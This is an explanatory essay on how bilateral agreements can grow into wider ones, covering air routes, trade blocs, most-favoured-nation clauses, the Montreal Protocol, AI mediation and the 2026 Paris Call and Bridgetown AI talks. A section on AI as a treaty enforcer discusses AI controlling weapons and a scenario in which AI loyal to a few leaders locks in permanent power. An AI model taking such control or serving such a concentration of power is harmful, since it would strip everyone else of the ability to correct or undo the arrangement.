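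The conference succeeded on the issues that needed every state's agreement and left those that could more easily be settled separately to pairs of states. For example, a pilot has to understand the signals at every airport, but a route between London and New York needs permission from only two governments.

Some air routes do need three states to agree. Singapore Airlines flies from Singapore to New York through Frankfurt and sells seats for the Atlantic crossing alone, which requires the consent of both Germany and the United States. Singapore's right to carry those passengers out of Germany is useless without the right to land them in New York. The value of one bilateral deal therefore depends on another, which the pair-by-pair formula doesn't account for.

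The network of deals also made some reforms harder. A traditional air agreement lets each government turn away the other country's airline unless that country's citizens own and control it. A Dutch airline that merged with a British one could therefore lose its right to fly to any country that objected, and removing this rule meant changing dozens of agreements.

From 1992, the United States signed "open skies" agreements that dropped most limits on routes and fares, first with the Netherlands and later with more than 100 other partners. In 2002, the European Court of Justice ruled that eight EU members had broken EU law in their air agreements with the United States, partly by favoring their own airlines. The EU and the United States signed a joint agreement in 2007. The bilateral deals led to a wider one, but this required a court whose authority all the European governments had already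 accepted.

### Building blocks or stumbling blocks?

The economist Jagdish Bhagwati asked in 1991 whether regional trade agreements were building blocks or stumbling blocks on the way to worldwide free trade. He came to fear that they were stumbling blocks. He compared the overlapping deals to a bowl of spaghetti, because the duty on a shirt may depend on which countries produced its cotton, cloth and buttons.

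Others were more hopeful. Lawrence Summers argued in the same year that economists should generally welcome any cut in trade barriers, however many countries made it. In 1993, Richard Baldwin described how agreements might spread like falling dominoes. A new agreement diverts trade from exporters outside it, who then press their own governments to join. When one joins, exporters still outside lose more, which gives their governments more reason to join.

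But a state that already has good bilateral deals may lose interest in a wider one, a danger that Philip Levy modeled in 1997. For example, a government might value the benefits of a worldwide agreement at 10 and the harm from political fights at home at 6, so it would sign. If bilateral deals have already given it 7 of the 10, the worldwide agreement adds only 3, so the government would not sign. The countries without good bilateral deals then lose their chance at a worldwide agreement. AI that finds excellent terms for a few well-connected pairs could make this more common.

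The evidence is mixed. In a 2006 paper, Nuno Limão studied the tariff cuts that the United States made for all its trading partners in the Uruguay Round, the worldwide trade talks that ended in 1994. He found that the United States cut tariffs less on goods it also imported under preferential agreements. He suggests that a large country offers special access to its market in exchange for cooperation on other matters, such as drugs or migration, and that this access is worth less to a partner if everyone gets it.

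Antoni Estevadeordal, Caroline Freund and Emanuel Ornelas found the opposite in ten Latin American countries between 1990 and 2001. When these countries cut a tariff for their partners, they tended to cut it for outsiders too. A likely reason is that preferences were costing them money. In the earlier shirt example, country A lost $1 a shirt by switching from the cheapest supplier to its partner, and it could end that loss by lowering the duty for everyone. The researchers didn't find this effect in customs unions, where members share one external tariff and can't lower it alone.

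A bilateral deal seems more likely to stand in the way of wider agreements when its members profit from keeping others out. Members of a compute limit would want others to join, since every outsider that keeps building weakens the limit. But they would have trouble persuading outsiders, who can enjoy the added safety without accepting the limit, whereas outsiders to a trade deal usually want to get in.

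### Clauses that let others in

Bilateral trade bargains can add up to a wider agreement when they are combined with a most-favoured-nation clause, which requires a state to give its partner any better treatment that it gives to anyone else. When 23 governments negotiated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947, they did most of the bargaining in pairs, in more than 100 sets of talks. The clause then extended each tariff cut to all 23. The agreement later grew into the World Trade Organization.

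The clause also prevents the loss in the shirt example. If country A has to drop its $3 duty for C as well as for B, it keeps buying C's shirts at $10. Its shoppers save $3 a shirt, its treasury loses the same amount, and no trade moves to the more expensive supplier. World trade rules exempt free-trade areas and customs unions from the clause, which allows most of the agreements that worried Bhagwati.

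The drawback of such a clause is free riding. C gets duty-free access to A's market without giving anything in return, and B will offer less for a concession it has to share. Negotiators reduced this problem by having each country bargain over a product mainly with its largest supplier, which would get most of the benefit anyway. AI could help find the right partner for each of thousands of products, and even bring several large suppliers into one bargain.

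Investment treaties contain similar clauses, with less predictable results. Emilio Maffezini, an Argentine investor, brought a case against Spain under a treaty that required him to spend 18 months in the Spanish courts before going to arbitration. Spain's treaty with Chile had no such requirement. In 2000, a tribunal let Maffezini use the most-favoured-nation clause to claim the better terms Chileans had. Other tribunals have read such clauses more narrowly. A state that grants a favor in one treaty may therefore grant it under many others without meaning to, and an AI adviser could check for this before the state signs.

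A most-favoured-nation clause can extend benefits to other states, but it can't impose duties on them. If China promised the United States that it would halve its data centers, no such clause would oblige India to halve its own. A treaty needs an accession clause to spread a duty, because that lets other states join on its existing terms.

One large trade bloc grew from an agreement between two countries. New Zealand and Singapore had a free-trade agreement from 2001, then negotiated a larger one with Chile and Brunei, which they signed in 2005 and left open to others. It became the starting point for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States joined in negotiating and then abandoned in 2017. The other 11 countries went ahead, and Britain joined them in December 2024. But existing members have to agree before anyone new can enter. China and Taiwan applied in September 2021, and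 both were still waiting four years later.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, may be the best precedent for a limit that tightens and gains members over time. About two dozen countries signed it at first, agreeing only to halve their use of the main chemicals. They soon tightened this to a complete phase-out, and every country has since joined. The treaty also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made free riding expensive. But it was never a bilateral deal, and industry had found affordable substitutes.

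### Could AI make agreements ratchet?

A 2026 essay that grew out of discussions at a Forethought retreat argues that AI could make small agreements grow much faster than this. It builds on AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's idea that AI could end the "Thucydides trap", in which rivalry between a rising power and an established one leads to war. The essay describes itself as speculative.

States could all save money by disarming together, but none dares to go first, because its neighbors could break their promises once it was weak. On this view, the world lacks an enforcer that can punish cheating and be trusted with secrets. Governments do this job within a country, which is why people there can rely on contracts. Powerful AI might do it between countries. States could give an AI system control of weapons, with strong guarantees that it would follow agreed rules indefinitely. No human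 institution can offer such guarantees.

This requires AI systems that can construct such a deal and that people trust to do so. Each side would have to verify the other's AI, but inspecting a model doesn't reliably show how it will behave. The essay suggests that rival AI systems could jointly train a successor, or keep one in joint custody. It also points out that the verification doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the deal looks better than the alternative.

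If a deal exists that everyone would accept, each side should prefer to give up its weapons for good rather than leave the balance of power open to a later challenge. A first agreement on a small matter should therefore lead to more, until the parties have settled nearly everything. This could happen very quickly by human standards.

States have signed investment treaties for more than 65 years without reaching a comprehensive settlement, so the later steps toward a wider agreement may not follow. Levy's mechanism could also stop a ratchet halfway, if the first few agreements removed the worst dangers and the rest no longer seemed worth fighting for. But the investment treaties had no common enforcer, and according to the essay, AI would supply one.

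The essay also mentions the American states, which handed control of their armed forces to a federal government. Their history shows how much the rule for joining matters. Their first constitution required all 13 states to approve any amendment, and in 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked a federal import duty. The 1787 Constitution took effect among the states that ratified it once nine had done so. Rhode Island was the last to ratify, in 1790, after the US Senate had voted to cut off trade with it.

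A settlement that lasts forever could be a disaster if the wrong people write it. The essay acknowledges that the deal would serve whoever held power when the parties made it. If the AI systems were loyal to political leaders personally, the leaders of a few major powers could take everything from everyone else and make this permanent. Human rulers die and empires face rivals, but a single AI system that enforced the rules worldwide might do neither. The enforcement that makes the promises believable would also make a bad bargain impossible to undo.

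One reader objected that as the stakes rise, each side may find the risk of losing the race intolerable and attack before any agreement is complete. The essay had conceded that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but added that higher stakes also put more pressure on everyone to negotiate. The reader also asked whether AI improves coordination faster than it increases the danger that someone takes everything.

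The chance of war before a full settlement is complete depends on how long the settlement takes to build up and how high the risk is each year. If it takes ten years and each year carries a 5% risk of war, the chance is 40%. If AI cuts the process to three years but rising stakes double the yearly risk, the chance falls to 27%. If the risk doubles and the process still takes ten years, the chance rises to 65%. Early agreements could also lower the yearly risk, as a hotline does, and would then be worth having even if no wider settlement followed.

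### Many parties at one table

States often split a problem into pairs because talks among many parties are slow. AI may reduce that delay. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, a system that helps small groups find common ground on political questions. Each member writes an opinion, and a language model drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule selects the winner. The members then criticize it, and the system revises it.

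In tests with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. Forethought has sketched a more general facilitator that would interview between 3 and 300 people separately, present a summary of their positions, and revise a proposal until the group was satisfied. The UN's 193 members would fit within that range, so one mediator could work from 193 confidential reports instead of running up to 18,528 bilateral negotiations.

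A mediator that sees everyone's positions can also find trades that no pair would. Suppose A has spare fishing quota that B wants, B has port capacity that C wants, and C has gas that A wants. No two can swap, because in each pair only one side has something the other wants, but a three-way exchange gives each state what it wants. Hospitals use computers to arrange kidney donations in loops like this. Among 20 states there are 1,140 groups of three, too many for diplomats to explore by hand. Under the pair-by-pair formula, all such exchanges would have zero value. Pairs could trade for cash instead, but governments are reluctant to sell some things.

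The experiments with the Habermas Machine give little evidence about whether states would keep such a deal, because the participants agreed on a statement without giving anything up for it. A group statement can also win a vote while some members dislike it, whereas any state can refuse to sign a treaty. AI facilitation therefore reduces the need to split a negotiation into pairs when the obstacle is the number of positions to reconcile. It helps much less when one state wants to free-ride or intends to use a veto.

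### Paris and Bridgetown

In November 2026, governments tried two routes to a wider agreement on AI within two weeks of each other. The first started with a small group of six countries and ten companies, which signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The call remains open to new endorsements, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) already lists nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By 23 November, French President Emmanuel Macron was reporting 18 heads of state and government, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

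The signers promise to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, to publish the findings that aren't sensitive, and to warn one another about serious incidents. Developers also promise to disclose known risks and to install ways of shutting their models down. Much of this is useful even if some countries don't sign. For example, a warning from Canada helps Norway whether or not China has signed. As the number of signers grew from six countries to 18 in two weeks, the number of pairs that could exchange warnings grew about tenfold, from 15 to 153.

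Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. She also notes that it sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. It provides for outside testing only "where appropriate". A small group can in principle agree on stricter terms than a large one, but this group included the companies that would have to obey them. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could sign even though their government didn't, which arms treaties don't allow companies to do.

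Macron wants to make agreement with the Call's principles a condition of access to markets. Like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, this could set off Baldwin's domino effect, because a developer that stayed out would lose customers. But it would need governments willing to anger Washington, and Chatham House, a British think tank, observes that the EU has been retreating from strict AI rules, partly for fear of an American backlash.

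The second route includes all states from the start. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and support for countries that can't carry them out alone. The next day, he told the Security Council that states should also agree on common ways to verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

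Guterres had already warned in September that voluntary pauses won't solve the problem if they are isolated, unevenly applied and impossible to verify (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Universal talks also bring in states that small groups leave out. Of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, 111 had never taken part in any discussion of AI.

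Agreements open to every state have drawbacks too. Chatham House warns that the UN's need for consensus pulls agreements toward the lowest common denominator, so the least willing state sets the terms. It also judges that the United States and China, the two states that matter most, have strong reasons to refuse. The United States sees no point in binding its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China can't accept inspectors with access to confidential models. The dialogue the two countries agreed on in September requires neither a binding treaty nor inspections.

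Some protections require neither a bilateral agreement nor a wider one. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that governments buying AI services should make it a condition of the sale that they can cut the services off in an emergency. A single government can put that in a contract, though a small country may need to buy jointly with others before a large supplier will accept it.

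An agreement among a small group of countries could still grow into a universal one. The tariff cuts of 1947 began among 23 governments, and most of the world adopted the system later. Chatham House thinks that durable AI governance may emerge only after a crisis, once inaction has become worse than cooperation. Governments would then be in a hurry, and extending an agreement that 18 countries had already tried would be much faster than negotiating a new one.
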